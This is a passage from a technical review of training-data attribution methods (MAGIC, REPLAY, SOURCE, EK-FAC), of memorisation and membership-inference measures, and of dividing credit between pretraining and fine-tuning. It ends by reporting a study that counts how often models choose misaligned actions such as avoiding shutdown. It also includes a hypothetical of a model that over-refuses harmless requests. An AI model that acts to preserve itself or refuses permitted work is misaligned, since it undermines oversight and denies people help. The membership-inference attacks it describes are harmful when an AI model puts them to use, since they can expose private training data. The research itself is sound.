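Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE by retraining networks on random subsets of tabular, image and text data, including GPT-2 on Wikipedia articles. With scores from a single training run, SOURCE had a higher LDS than EK-FAC and three other methods on every task. Its advantage was clearest for small networks trained for only three passes on partly corrupted data. There it did better than TracIn, which adds up gradient similarity over several checkpoints, and TracIn did better than EK-FAC. All the methods were much worse at predicting the effect of removing a single example. SOURCE with six checkpoints takes about six times as much computation as EK-FAC.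 It estimates an average over possible data orders because it doesn't use each example's actual position in the run.

### REPLAY and MAGIC

Tracking D forwards is wasteful when there are many examples, because each one needs its own D, as large as the model. Working backwards needs only one such vector for each behaviour measure. MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom introduced, does this exactly:

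1. Fine-tune the model with every random choice fixed.
2. Compute the gradient of the behaviour measure at the final weights.
3. Go back to the last update. Use the gradient to calculate how the multiplier of each example in that batch affected the behaviour measure through this update, and record the result.
4. Convert the gradient into one for the weights as they were before the update.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the base model, then add up the records for each example.

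In the one-weight model, the gradient starts at 1 and shrinks by a tenth with each step back, and the total is the same −0.01036.

Step 3 is difficult because it needs the training state from before each update, in reverse order. Most developers train with Adam, an optimiser that keeps two running averages for every weight, so the training state is three times as large as the model. For a fully fine-tuned 7-billion-weight model, one state takes up 84 gigabytes at the usual four bytes per number. Saving all 370 states of a short run would take about 31 terabytes.

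Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, solve this with an algorithm called REPLAY, which saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed. In a run of eight steps, for example, REPLAY first trains the model and saves state 0 (the base model) and state 4. It trains again from state 4 to recover states 6 and 7, differentiates the last two updates, and deletes those states. It then trains from state 4 to recover state 5 and differentiates the fifth and sixth updates. Finally, it treats the first four steps the same way, starting from state 0. It never holds more than four states at once. For longer runs, the storage grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

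The recomputation also grows slowly, and in practice one MAGIC calculation takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. Quirke and colleagues added a variant that needs less recomputation but more storage. One scheme with this tradeoff would save every twentieth state of a 400-step run, then rebuild the steps in between, 20 at a time. It would hold about 40 states and repeat each training step only once.

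MAGIC needs little compute when there is only one behaviour measure. Ilyas and Engstrom report that on an image task it took 15 minutes on one graphics processor, while EK-FAC and TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection, took 20 to 100 times longer. But each further behaviour measure needs another backward pass through training, so estimating influence on 50 separate test answers would take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs.

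A rerun shows how one removal affects every behaviour we care to test, while one MAGIC calculation predicts how every possible removal affects one behaviour measure. A developer who already suspects a batch of examples should rerun fine-tuning without it. MAGIC is more useful when nobody knows which of 5,900 examples to suspect. The behaviour measure can also be an average over hundreds of answers without extra computation, provided the developer doesn't need a separate prediction for each answer.

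### Why training has to be smooth

When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training, the derivatives were often infinite and generally of little use. One cause is that each update multiplies the effects of earlier updates by some factor. In directions where the loss curves downwards, this factor is greater than 1, so small effects grow.

Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, observed this growth in a model with 86 million weights that they trained from scratch on web text and arithmetic. The gradient grew by 0.4% to 0.5% with each step backwards through training. Over 30,518 steps it exceeded the largest number the software could store, and 45% of the training blocks had no finite score. Capping the gradient made the scores finite but not accurate, with an LDS of 0.22 for one seed and 0.17 for another. At the same rate, the gradient would grow only four- to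 sixfold over a 370-step fine-tuning run.

Adam causes a second problem because it divides each weight's step by the square root of a running average of squared slopes, and the square root function is extremely steep near zero. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore add a small constant inside the square root. If the running average is 10⁻¹², a constant of 10⁻⁶ reduces the steepness from 500,000 to 500. Quirke and colleagues describe this constant as a sensitive setting.

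A finite derivative can still be useless if it changes quickly. Suppose raising an example's multiplier by 1% lowers a test loss by 0.01, and raising it by another 1% increases the loss by 0.02. A straight line through the first point would not predict the effect of removing the example. MAGIC therefore requires training to be smooth, meaning a small change in the data changes the derivative only slightly.

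Engstrom and colleagues check for smoothness by training once on the original data, once on slightly altered data, and once on data altered twice as much. They then test whether the second half of the alteration moved each weight in the same direction as the first half. For an image network, they improved smoothness by making the network wider, rearranging some of its layers and scaling down its output. These changes slightly reduced its accuracy.

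Fine-tuning also makes smoothness easier to achieve. Ilyas and Engstrom found that a few hundred steps of ordinary training before the traced run were enough to make it smooth, and a pretrained model has had far more. The requirement still matters when investigating an existing model. If its developer used ordinary Adam settings or didn't record the seed, MAGIC may have to trace a new run that only resembles the original.

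Lee and colleagues also tested short runs from saved checkpoints, which are similar to fine-tuning. In four 100-step runs with a 152-million-weight model, the median LDS was at least 0.99 in three runs and at least 0.86 in the fourth. With the smaller model, extending a run to 400 steps lowered the score to −0.08. Cutting the batch from 512 blocks to 64 lowered it to 0.08, although this also changed the number of steps. These results are a good reason to check the scores against a few reruns before relying on them. They don't set a general limit on run length, since Quirke and colleagues' GPT-2 test below took about 288 steps with batches of 64.

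### How well the predictions match reruns

Ilyas and Engstrom's largest test used Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion weights. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 270,000 instruction examples and predicted its loss on multiple-choice exam questions. When they removed a random 1% of the examples, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.97, while EK-FAC and TRAK did no better than chance. MAGIC's predicted losses also had roughly the right magnitude without rescaling.

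Results in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) suggest that how fast MAGIC's predictions worsen as more data is removed depends on the training run. For an image network trained from scratch, MAGIC's LDS was 0.91 with 1% of the data removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. For a 92-million-weight language model fine-tuned from a fixed checkpoint on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 at both removal levels. The two tests differ in many ways, but the language model result fits the evidence that fine-tuning often stays fairly close to linear.

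Quirke and colleagues compared four methods on the same task. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, computed scores for 50 test passages, and checked them against 400 reruns:

| Method | What it uses | LDS | Ordinary (Pearson) correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every update of the run | 0.983 | 0.979 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 | 0.431 |
| EK-FAC | One checkpoint | 0.257 | 0.295 |
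| TrackStar | One checkpoint, with compressed gradients | 0.184 | 0.206 |

Squaring the ordinary correlation gives the share of variation between reruns that a method accounts for. That share is about 96% for MAGIC, 19% for SOURCE, 9% for EK-FAC and 4% for TrackStar. The gap between MAGIC and SOURCE is far larger than the gaps among the other three, so most of the gain comes from following the actual run exactly. Quirke and colleagues advise using the feasible method closest to full unrolling. They make an exception for studies with many separate questions, where EK-FAC and TrackStar can reuse stored gradients.

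### Many test answers from fewer calculations

Chen and colleagues developed two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that spread a limited number of REPLAY calculations over many test answers. The influences form a table with a row for each test answer and a column for each training example. MAGIC computes one row at a time. But because differentiation is linear, starting REPLAY from a weighted sum of the test answers' gradients gives the same weighted sum of their rows.

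Suppose two rows are (4, 2, 0) and (2, 4, 0). One calculation on their sum gives (6, 6, 0). The best estimate of either row that is a multiple of this result is (3, 3, 0). This estimate shows that the first two examples matter to both answers and the third to neither, but not which of the first two matters more to each answer. More calculations on different sums improve the estimates.

The right multiple for each row depends on how much the unknown row overlaps with the measured sum. Gunn (2026), in *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, observed that one forward pass through training gives this overlap for all rows at once. The pass changes every example's multiplier in proportion to its entry in the measured sum and tracks how the final weights respond. The dot product of that response with each test answer's gradient is the overlap.

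The two methods differ in which sums they measure. MAGE chooses those that capture most of the variation among the test answers' gradients, to minimise the total squared error of the table. Answers with large influences dominate that total. SPELL also estimates the length of each row as it goes along and divides by it, so that every answer counts about equally. The table gives the average LDS for 500 test answers when Chen and colleagues removed 1% of the fine-tuning data from their story model:

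| Method | 50 calculations | 100 calculations |
|---|---|---|
| SPELL | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Random sums | 0.32 | 0.45 |
| MAGE | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| The first 50 or 100 answers, one at a time | 0.27 | 0.41 |

Running MAGIC separately for all 500 answers gave a score of 0.995, so cutting the calculations fivefold lowered the score by almost half. MAGE reconstructed the table more accurately than SPELL, with a relative error of 0.53 against 0.73 after 100 calculations, but predicted reruns less well. The contrast was sharper for the image network, where MAGE's relative error was only 0.16 but its LDS was 0.34, because it recovered the few rows with large influences and missed many others.

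These methods help when someone needs a separate estimate for each of hundreds of answers. If only the average over those answers is needed, one ordinary MAGIC calculation takes less compute and is more accurate.

### One seed, random removals and test losses

MAGIC's near-perfect scores come from tests in which the reruns share the original run's seed and data order. The scores therefore measure how well it predicts changes in one particular model, not the average change over seeds, and *Position* (2026) notes that researchers often confuse the two. SOURCE estimates the average, so a fixed-seed test puts it at a disadvantage, though this may not explain the whole gap.

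The two questions can have very different answers. Lee and colleagues scored the same training blocks in runs with different seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, and the correlation between the rankings was never above 0.09. If scores from any two seeds correlate at 0.05, the average over 19 seeds would correlate at only about 0.7 with the true average. Each calculation takes as much compute as three to five training runs, so 19 of them would take as much as 57 to 95 runs for one behaviour measure. Their models were still learning arithmetic, and rankings may carry over better between fine-tuning runs, where Vary and colleagues found less seed noise.

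Broad patterns were more stable than the rankings of single blocks. In every comparison, worked arithmetic examples and simple arithmetic facts were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful blocks. Their average score was close to zero, but when Lee and colleagues continued training without the worked examples, an eighth of the data, the model solved none of the 200 test problems. It solved 148 when they instead removed the same amount of data at random. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic. Either way, even if each score were accurate for small changes, adding them up would have badly misjudged the effect of removing the whole group.

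The tests also used random removals, which rarely remove every example that teaches the same thing. For the two duplicate sentences described earlier, MAGIC would predict almost no effect from removing both. Gunn makes the same criticism of all methods that assume effects add up, and proposes using second and higher derivatives, which describe how one example's effect depends on others. For 5,900 examples, the second derivatives alone would fill a table of 35 million entries, so Gunn's method measures them only along random combinations of examples. Gunn proves that the error can be made arbitrarily small if the higher derivatives shrink fast enough, but has checked that condition only on a minimal language model. Halving the error takes about four times as much computation.

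Quirke and colleagues did test a deliberate removal, on a larger model. They used LoRA to fine-tune a 7-billion-weight model, which its developers had pretrained on filtered data, on 130 million tokens of text, mostly related to hazardous biology. They used MAGIC to score every token by its effect on the model's average loss on a biosecurity test. Fine-tuning again without the highest-scoring 10% of tokens raised that loss by 0.062, while removing a random 10% raised it by 0.003. MAGIC had therefore found tokens that affected the loss, but the experiment doesn't show whether it predicted the size of the effect, or whether a method needing less compute would have found the same tokens.

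All of these comparisons with reruns used losses on fixed answers. A judged rate has no direct gradient, because it depends on sampled text and a judge's verdict. Quirke and colleagues' software gets around this by sampling several replies to each prompt and having another model score them. It then weights the gradient of each reply's log-probability by how far its score is above or below the average. The resulting gradient points towards weights that would make high-scoring replies more likely, and MAGIC can trace it back through training like any other gradient. But the result depends on which replies the model produced, and the sample may not include a reply that the model almost never gives.

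## Memorisation as a measure of what fine-tuning added

An influence method can estimate how a training example affects any behaviour we choose. Research on memorisation mostly looks at one behaviour, how well the model predicts the example's own text. Anyone with the dataset can test this on a finished model, and the result matters directly when the text is private. Whether it is also a good general measure of how much the model learned from its fine-tuning data depends on which kind of memorisation we measure.

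### Reproduction, counterfactual memorisation and membership inference

Verbatim reproduction is when a model writes out a training text word for word. In *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) distinguish two ways to test for it. A text is discoverable if the model completes it when given its true beginning, and extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt that produces it. Most researchers supply 50 tokens and check the next 50. One changed comma is enough to prevent an exact match, so some researchers also count near matches, often using a threshold of 0.75 on BLEU, a similarity score from 0 to 1 based on shared runs of words. Counting near matches this way can double the amount of memorisation they find.

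Counterfactual memorisation compares models trained on a text with models that were not. If a model can recite a famous speech, but would recite it just as well without the copy in the fine-tuning dataset, the counterfactual memorisation of that copy is zero.

Membership inference is the task of guessing whether a given text was in a model's training data. Ilić, Cvejoski and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models*, trained a classifier to do this. Labelled examples are easy to make, because anyone who fine-tunes a model knows which texts it trained on. Success is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a random text from the training data scores higher than a random text from outside it, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier. The classifier reached 0.865 on models fine-tuned on code, although it had learned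 only from natural language. A high AUC shows that training left a detectable trace of the texts, but that trace may be a slight rise in a few token probabilities, too small for the model to recite anything or behave differently.

### An example's influence on itself

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated counterfactual memorisation for image classifiers, and Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the definition to text:

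mem(x) = E[M(θ(S), x) | x in S] − E[M(θ(S), x) | x not in S]

Here S is a random subset of the dataset and θ(S) is the model after training on it. M scores how well that model predicts the text x, for example by the share of tokens it guesses correctly. E is the average over subsets and seeds. If we score the models on a different text x′ and still compare those trained with and without x, the formula gives the influence of x on x′, so counterfactual memorisation is an example's influence on itself.

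One set of training runs is enough to estimate it for every example:

1. Draw many random subsets of the dataset, all of the same size.
2. Train one model on each subset.
3. Score every model on every text.
4. For each text, average the scores of the models that trained on it, and subtract the average for those that did not.

Suppose four models score 0.91, 0.84, 0.89 and 0.86 on a text, and only the first and third trained on it. The memorisation estimate is the average score of those two minus the average of the other two, or 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. For another text, we would regroup the same four models by which of them trained on that text. By Feldman and Zhang's bound, 400 runs on random halves of a dataset estimate the memorisation of each example with a typical error of at most 0.1. Removing one example at a time would take on the order of 590,000 runs to reach that accuracy for 5,900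 examples.

The two procedures measure slightly different things. With the full dataset, removing one of the two duplicate sentences described earlier has no effect. With random halves, the other copy is missing about half the time, so each copy scores about 40 points, half of what it adds when the other is absent. Feldman and Zhang note that with halves the estimate is close to the Shapley value. They trained on 70% of the data instead, to stay nearer to the full dataset while still leaving each example out often enough.

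As a shortcut, they also trained one image network on all the data, froze everything except its last layer, and retrained only that layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 examples with memorisation above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained the whole network on each subset. The frozen layers had already learned from every example, including those left out of the subset. For the same reason, runs that estimate memorisation in fine-tuning must start from the base model, not from the fine-tuned one.

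For each of three text collections, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 language models of about 112 million weights, each on a random quarter of roughly two million documents. Texts in capital letters, tables and documents in several languages scored highest for memorisation. Two almost identical notices about stock options scored low, at about 0.036. The hardest texts also scored low, because the models predicted them badly even after training on them. Scores rose with the number of passes through the data.

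Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) point out in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* that these averages describe a training procedure, not one particular model. An influence function could estimate self-influence for one model without retraining, but the estimate would have the errors described earlier.

### Why memorisation can miss most of the effect

Suppose the base model guesses 60% of the tokens in a text correctly. After fine-tuning on a dataset that includes the text, it guesses 90%. After fine-tuning on the same dataset without the text, it guesses 85%. We can split the total change in two:

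0.90 − 0.60 = (0.90 − 0.85) + (0.85 − 0.60)

Fine-tuning added 0.30 to the score on the text, but the text's counterfactual memorisation is only 0.05. The other 0.25 came from the rest of the dataset, which may share the text's subject, vocabulary or layout. If every text in the dataset had these scores, the average memorisation would be 0.05, and nobody could recover the 0.30 from it.

Memorisation can also be larger than the total change. If fine-tuning on the other texts lowered accuracy on this text from 0.60 to 0.50, and including it in the fine-tuning data raised accuracy to 0.90, its memorisation would be 0.40 and the total change would still be 0.30.

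### Discounting what the base model already knew

Testing only whether the fine-tuned model can reproduce a text means attributing any text it can recite to its training on that text. Lesci and colleagues show that this assumes the model would never have produced the text without that training. The assumption is reasonable for a long and unusual passage, but not for a short or predictable one.

The simplest correction is to run the same test on the base model and discard every text it already reproduces, as Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) did in *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*. But a text still counts as new if the base model got 49 of its 50 tokens right. After discarding exact matches, Borkar and colleagues found that between 1% and 27% of the sequences their models memorised had a very low loss under the base model, which could nearly reproduce many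 of them.

Comparing token probabilities uses more information than testing whether the model reproduces a text. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) describes an attack called EZ-MIA, which uses the base model as a reference and focuses on tokens where the fine-tuned model's first guess is wrong. Where the first guess is right, both models usually give the correct token a high probability, whether or not the text was in the fine-tuning data. Suppose the correct surname in a letter had a probability of 0.01 under the base model and has 0.08 after fine-tuning, but the fine-tuned model still gives another surname a higher probability. A rise like this is typical of texts in the fine-tuning data, and a reproduction test would not detect it.

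Subtracting the base model's score gives the total effect of fine-tuning on a text, which was 0.30 in the example above. To find the part due to training on the text itself, we also need to know how much the model improved on similar texts that it did not train on. Lesci and colleagues use a method from economics called difference-in-differences:

memorisation ≈ (after − before, on training texts) − (after − before, on held-out texts)

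Suppose accuracy rises from 0.60 to 0.90 on the training texts, and from 0.62 to 0.87 on held-out texts from the same source. The estimate of memorisation is the difference between the two gains, 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.05. Comparing only the final scores would give 0.03, because the held-out texts were slightly easier for the model before fine-tuning.

The method assumes that the model would have improved as much on the training texts as on the held-out ones if it had not been trained on them, and that training on a text has no effect before it happens. It gives an average for a group of texts, not a score for each, but it describes the one model that a developer has. Lesci and colleagues applied it to checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion weights. Larger models memorised more and retained it for longer. At the end of the first pass through the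 data, the models had memorised the most recent batches most strongly, perhaps because the learning rate had fallen by then and later updates overwrote less.

For a fine-tuning dataset, the base model can serve as "before" and the fine-tuned model as "after", so the estimate needs no reruns. However, duplicates can make the estimate too high. If many training texts have copies elsewhere in the dataset and the held-out texts do not, the training texts would have improved more than the held-out texts even if the model had seen each training text one fewer time.

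A further approach asks whether the model ties a passage to its particular context. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, split a text into a beginning p and an ending s, and compute

P(s | p) / P(s)

P(s | p) is the probability that the model continues the beginning p with the ending s. P(s) is the average probability of s after thousands of other beginnings, drawn at random from the training data. A text counts as memorised if both P(s | p) and the ratio P(s | p) / P(s) exceed set thresholds. A phrase ending in "Saginaw Bay" had a ratio of 2.9, while one ending in "Autonomie Club" had a ratio of 3,358.

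In the largest OPT and Llama models that Tiwari and colleagues tested, 55% to 90% of the texts that would pass an ordinary reproduction criterion failed this one. On 50 passages from Wikipedia, the logarithm of the ratio correlated at 0.71 with counterfactual memorisation, which they measured by retraining a small GPT-2 model without each passage. The metric needs no retraining, but its thresholds need calibration for each model and don't guarantee a fixed false-alarm rate.

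The ratio discounts common endings, whether or not the base model could already reproduce them. Suppose fine-tuning teaches a model to close every letter with a company's standard disclaimer. The disclaimer becomes likely after almost any beginning, so its ratio is low even though fine-tuning added it. A line of poetry that the base model could already reproduce would have a high ratio, wrongly suggesting that fine-tuning added it. Computing the ratio for both models would expose the error about the poetry but not the one about the disclaimer. Tiwari and colleagues also warn that their way of sampling beginnings may give biased results for post-trained models, which include many base models in the wide sense used here.

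### Near-duplicates

The measures' results differ most for repeated text. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-answer pairs. Of these pairs, 1,000 were unique. The other 500 were 100 questions in five versions each, one with the original answer and four with a single token of the answer replaced at random.

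| | Unique records | Records with near-duplicates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-influence (fall in loss) | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Similarity of the model's answer to the training answer (BLEU) | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Largest influence divided by second largest | 9.1 | 1.3 |

Near-duplicates cut self-influence to about a third, but the models' answers were five times as similar to the training answers. Ranking the records by counterfactual memorisation to find privacy risks would have put them in the wrong order. Meeus and colleagues also cite earlier evidence that near-duplicates make a record easier to detect by membership inference.

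The five versions evidently replaced one another only in part. If any one of them had taught the model as much as all five, self-influence would have fallen much further, because a random half leaves out all four of the others only one time in sixteen. Zhang and colleagues saw the same tendency in ordinary news text, where the correlation between memorisation and the number of duplicates was −0.39 among about 38,000 articles with near-duplicates.

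The last row of the table suggests a remedy. When an example's influence on itself is barely larger than another example's influence on it, the two examples probably contain the same material. A developer can then group them and measure the effect of leaving out the whole group. Meeus and colleagues used the ratio of these two influences to find near-identical photographs in a standard image dataset.

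### Predicting memorisation before fine-tuning

Borkar and colleagues tried to predict, from the base model alone, which texts it would memorise during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Pythia-1.4B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets: web pages (FineWeb), books (PG-19), mathematics (OpenWebMath), code (The Stack), chatbot conversations (WildChat) and company emails (Enron). Each dataset had a million sequences of 128 tokens, and each model trained on it for one epoch. A sequence counted as memorised if the fine-tuned model, given 50 tokens, produced the next 50 exactly and the base model did not.

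For every sequence, they computed six features without fine-tuning the model:

- how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text
- the base model's perplexity, which is its average loss turned into an exponential, and the variance of the loss across tokens
- the length of the gradient of the loss on the sequence
- how much the loss on the sequence falls after one gradient step on that sequence alone, both in absolute terms and as a share of the starting loss.

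They discarded the weight change after each such step. To first order, the fall in loss equals the learning rate times the squared length of the gradient, so it is the example's influence on itself at the start of fine-tuning. In Pythia, the average relative fall was 1.5 to 13 times as large for memorised sequences as for the others, depending on the dataset.

A classifier then learned from one completed fine-tuning run how these features relate to memorisation. To check that it did more than spot copies, Borkar and colleagues removed duplicates before computing the AUC. They then used the classifier to rank a fresh million sequences, with duplicates left in, and compared the ranking with a second fine-tuning run. The results for Pythia-1.4B were:

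| Dataset | Memorised in first run | AUC | Share of memorised sequences in top 1% | The same, ranking by perplexity alone | Share of top 1% that was memorised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PG-19 | 0.053% | 0.999 | 97.9% | 96.4% | 6.1% |
| FineWeb | 0.015% | 0.997 | 94.6% | 89.1% | 0.9% |
| Enron | 4.59% | 0.985 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| OpenWebMath | 0.31% | 0.983 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 10.7% |
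| The Stack | 2.56% | 0.944 | 32.8% | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| WildChat | 4.09% | 0.900 | 7.2% | 7.3% | 28.2% |

The first run had used up the Enron emails. On web pages, someone who inspected the top 10,000 sequences would find nearly all the memorised ones, but fewer than 100 of those inspected would be memorised. The model memorised so many sequences from chatbot conversations that even a perfect ranking could fit only about a quarter of them into the top 1%. The classifier's top 1% contained 7.2% of them, and its top 10% contained 37.5%.

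Ranking by perplexity needs no earlier run, and for Pythia it did almost as well as the classifier on every dataset except OpenWebMath. On books, the gap was wider for the other two models, at 16 to 17 percentage points. For conversations, the number of copies within the dataset was the best predictor. With duplicates left in, the number of copies and the compressibility of the text gave an AUC of 0.96 for Pythia on WildChat, compared with 0.79 for the loss-based features.

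Repetition also helps explain which texts the models memorised. Borkar and colleagues compared memorised sequences with others that had a similar starting loss and a similar fall in loss after one step. Among the mathematics texts that Pythia learned quickly, the eight-token phrases of a typical memorised sequence occurred about 4,700 times elsewhere in the fine-tuning data, compared with 35 times for comparable sequences that it did not memorise. Random examples of memorised web text include cookie notices, Bible verses and part of the American Declaration of Independence. Much of this text would probably have low counterfactual memorisation, because the models also saw the same words in other examples. Borkar and colleagues predict something closer to the total effect of the dataset on a text.

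They also tested whether removing the flagged sequences reduces memorisation, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-1.5B again on what was left. The table gives the percentage of sequences memorised:

| Dataset | Full data | Random 10% removed | Top 1% removed | Top 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack | 3.72 | 3.65 | 3.04 | 1.87 |
| OpenWebMath | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| FineWeb | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0 | 0 |
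| PG-19 | 0.072 | 0.067 | 0.003 | 0 |
| WildChat | 4.87 | 4.54 | 4.32 | 2.90 |

The flagged sequences mattered far more than random ones, and three seeds on The Stack gave almost identical results. But removing flagged code had a weaker effect than the ranking would suggest. In the separate test, the top 10% contained 86% of the code sequences that this model memorised, yet removing that 10% only halved the memorisation rate. Near-duplicates of the removed code may have stayed in the dataset, or the model may have memorised other sequences instead.

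Memorisation increased with model size. Borkar and colleagues fitted the memorisation rate as a power of the number of weights, using five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion weights. The exponent was 0.43 for code, 0.39 for conversations and 0.83 for web pages, so a model ten times as large would memorise about 2.7, 2.5 and 6.8 times as much, respectively. Five models are few for such a fit, and the 95% interval for the code exponent is 0.15 to 0.72. Prediction became harder in the largest models. On conversations, the AUC fell from 0.88 for the smallest model to 0.81 for the largest.

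The classifier forecasts what a new fine-tuning run will memorise before that run starts, but it needs the results of an earlier run to learn from. The earlier run can use other data or another model. For Pythia, classifiers trained on one dataset reached an AUC of at least 0.907 on every other dataset except WildChat, where they reached 0.77 to 0.85. The average AUC was 0.924 when classifiers were applied to a different model family, compared with 0.964 within a family. A classifier trained on the results of the half-billion-weight Qwen model predicted what the 14-billion-weight model would memorise with an AUC of 0.91 on code, as good as one trained on the large model's own results. On conversations, its AUC was only 0.73.

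This ability to borrow results matters for small datasets because they may contain too few memorised sequences to train a classifier on. At the rate for web pages, a fine-tuning dataset of 5,900 examples would contain about one. Developers also often train on small datasets for several passes, which Zhang and colleagues found increases memorisation. Borkar and colleagues used a single pass, so their experiments did not test this effect, and they did not study instruction data.

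The compute the forecast needs is another reason for doubt. Borkar and colleagues used about 1,100 GPU hours to compute the features, mostly for the two largest models, and about 370 for all their fine-tuning and memorisation tests. A developer with a small dataset could often just fine-tune the model, test every text, remove those it reproduces and fine-tune again. The forecast is more attractive when the developer uses only perplexity, which needs no gradients.

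### From memorisation to other behaviour

A memorisation score can correctly identify a serious leak without measuring how fine-tuning changed the rest of the model's behaviour. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 customer conversations, one of which contains a private phone number, and the model then gives the number to anyone who types that customer's name. The model has memorised the number by any of the measures above. But its tone, its advice and how readily it refuses requests may be exactly as they would have been without that conversation.

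Suppose a different example shows the assistant declining a harmless request and then giving 300 tokens of rambling explanation. After training on it, the model declines 40% of harmless requests instead of 10%. The token that begins the refusal is now four times as likely, which lowers the loss on that token by 1.39. If the rest of the explanation is no easier to predict than before, the average loss over the whole answer falls by less than 0.005. The model can't reproduce the example, and its memorisation score is close to zero, even though its behaviour has changed a great deal.

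One example would rarely have such a large effect, but many examples together easily can. Suppose a model has two weights, the phone number example has the gradient (0, 1), and each of 5,000 pieces of bad advice has the gradient (0.01, 0). In a single step on all of them, the phone number example lowers its own loss by 1 unit, and each piece of advice lowers its own loss by 0.0001 units. But the gradients add up to (50, 1), so the loss on each piece of advice falls by 0.5 units, almost entirely because of the other 4,999. Any behaviour that depends on the first weight changes a lot, and the phone number example contributes nothing to that change.

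Experiments on real data show some link between memorisation and influence on other texts, but mostly on very similar ones. In Zhang and colleagues' news data, only training articles with fairly high memorisation scores strongly influenced any test article, and the strongest influences were between nearly identical articles. The largest influence on any test article dropped for scores above 0.4. Many of the training articles in that range were badly formatted and contained little that could help with other texts. The models were small, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that larger ones would also transfer information between differently worded texts.

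Feldman and Zhang found that memorised images can be useful. About 32% of the images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for the same number of random images. When Borkar and colleagues removed the 10% of sequences most likely to be memorised, accuracy on five general tests changed by at most 1.7 points, and perplexity on new text from the same source rose by at most 1.6%. The results probably differ partly because the studies defined memorisation differently. Counterfactual memorisation is high for rare examples whose information appears nowhere else in the data, while verbatim reproduction is more likely for text that is repeated in the data. None of these tests measured behaviour such as refusing requests or giving harmful advice.

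Removing a random fifth of the bad career advice that Paulo and colleagues studied made little difference, so the advice probably resembles the 5,000 small gradients more than the phone number. Deleting the few texts that a model trained on this advice can recite would protect any private details in them, but the remaining advice would probably affect the model almost as much as before.

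## Dividing credit between pretraining and fine-tuning

### One behaviour, two stages

The estimates described so far take the base model as given. A developer whose fine-tuned model misbehaves may also want to know how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, for example to decide whether to change the pretraining data or the fine-tuning data.

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives bad advice in 60% of its replies, and its base model gives it in 5%. A network with random weights, fine-tuned on the same small dataset, would never give bad advice, because it could hardly write a sentence.

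| | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Without pretraining | 0% | 0% |
| With pretraining | 5% | 60% |

Removing fine-tuning lowers the rate from 60% to 5%, and removing pretraining lowers it to 0%, so fine-tuning seems to account for 55 points and pretraining for all 60. The two estimates add up to 115 points because 55 of the points need both stages and are included in both estimates.

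The Shapley value, used earlier to divide credit between two sentences, can also divide it between pretraining and fine-tuning. Pretraining adds 5 points on its own and 60 when fine-tuning is also present, so its share is the average, 32.5. Fine-tuning adds 0 on its own and 55 after pretraining, so its share is 27.5. The shares now add up to the total gain of 60 points.

This division credits each stage with what it does alone and splits the remaining 55 points equally. The equal split is usually justified as fair, since neither stage has a better claim to a gain that needs both, but its fairness isn't evidence about how a network works. Without fine-tuning, the rate would fall by 55 points, not by the 27.5 credited to fine-tuning. The split also doesn't mean that some of the bad replies came from fine-tuning and the others from pretraining. If we credit the stages in the order in which they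 happen, pretraining gets 5 points and fine-tuning gets 55, which also adds up to 60.

The shares also depend on the baseline. A model pretrained on different text is usually a more informative baseline than an untrained network. Even with that baseline, the size of the interaction depends on whether we measure changes as differences or ratios. Suppose new pretraining text raises the rate of a behaviour from 10% to 20%, new fine-tuning data does the same, and both changes together raise it to 40%. The separate gains add up to 20 percentage points and the joint gain is 30, so 10 points belong to the combination. Measured as ratios, there is no interaction to divide, because each change doubles the rate whether or not the other is present.

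### The same post-training after different pretraining

Interactions between stages can be large in real models. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-weight models on about 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on ordinary text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems behaving either badly or well in high-stakes situations. They then gave all four models the same post-training, using 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse replies, far more data than in the fine-tuning datasets at issue here.

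The behaviour measure was the share of 2,671 two-option questions on which a model chose the misaligned action, such as avoiding shutdown:

| Pretraining text | Before post-training | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 34.9% | −9.8 |
| AI discussion filtered out | 30.9% | 30.8% | −0.1 |
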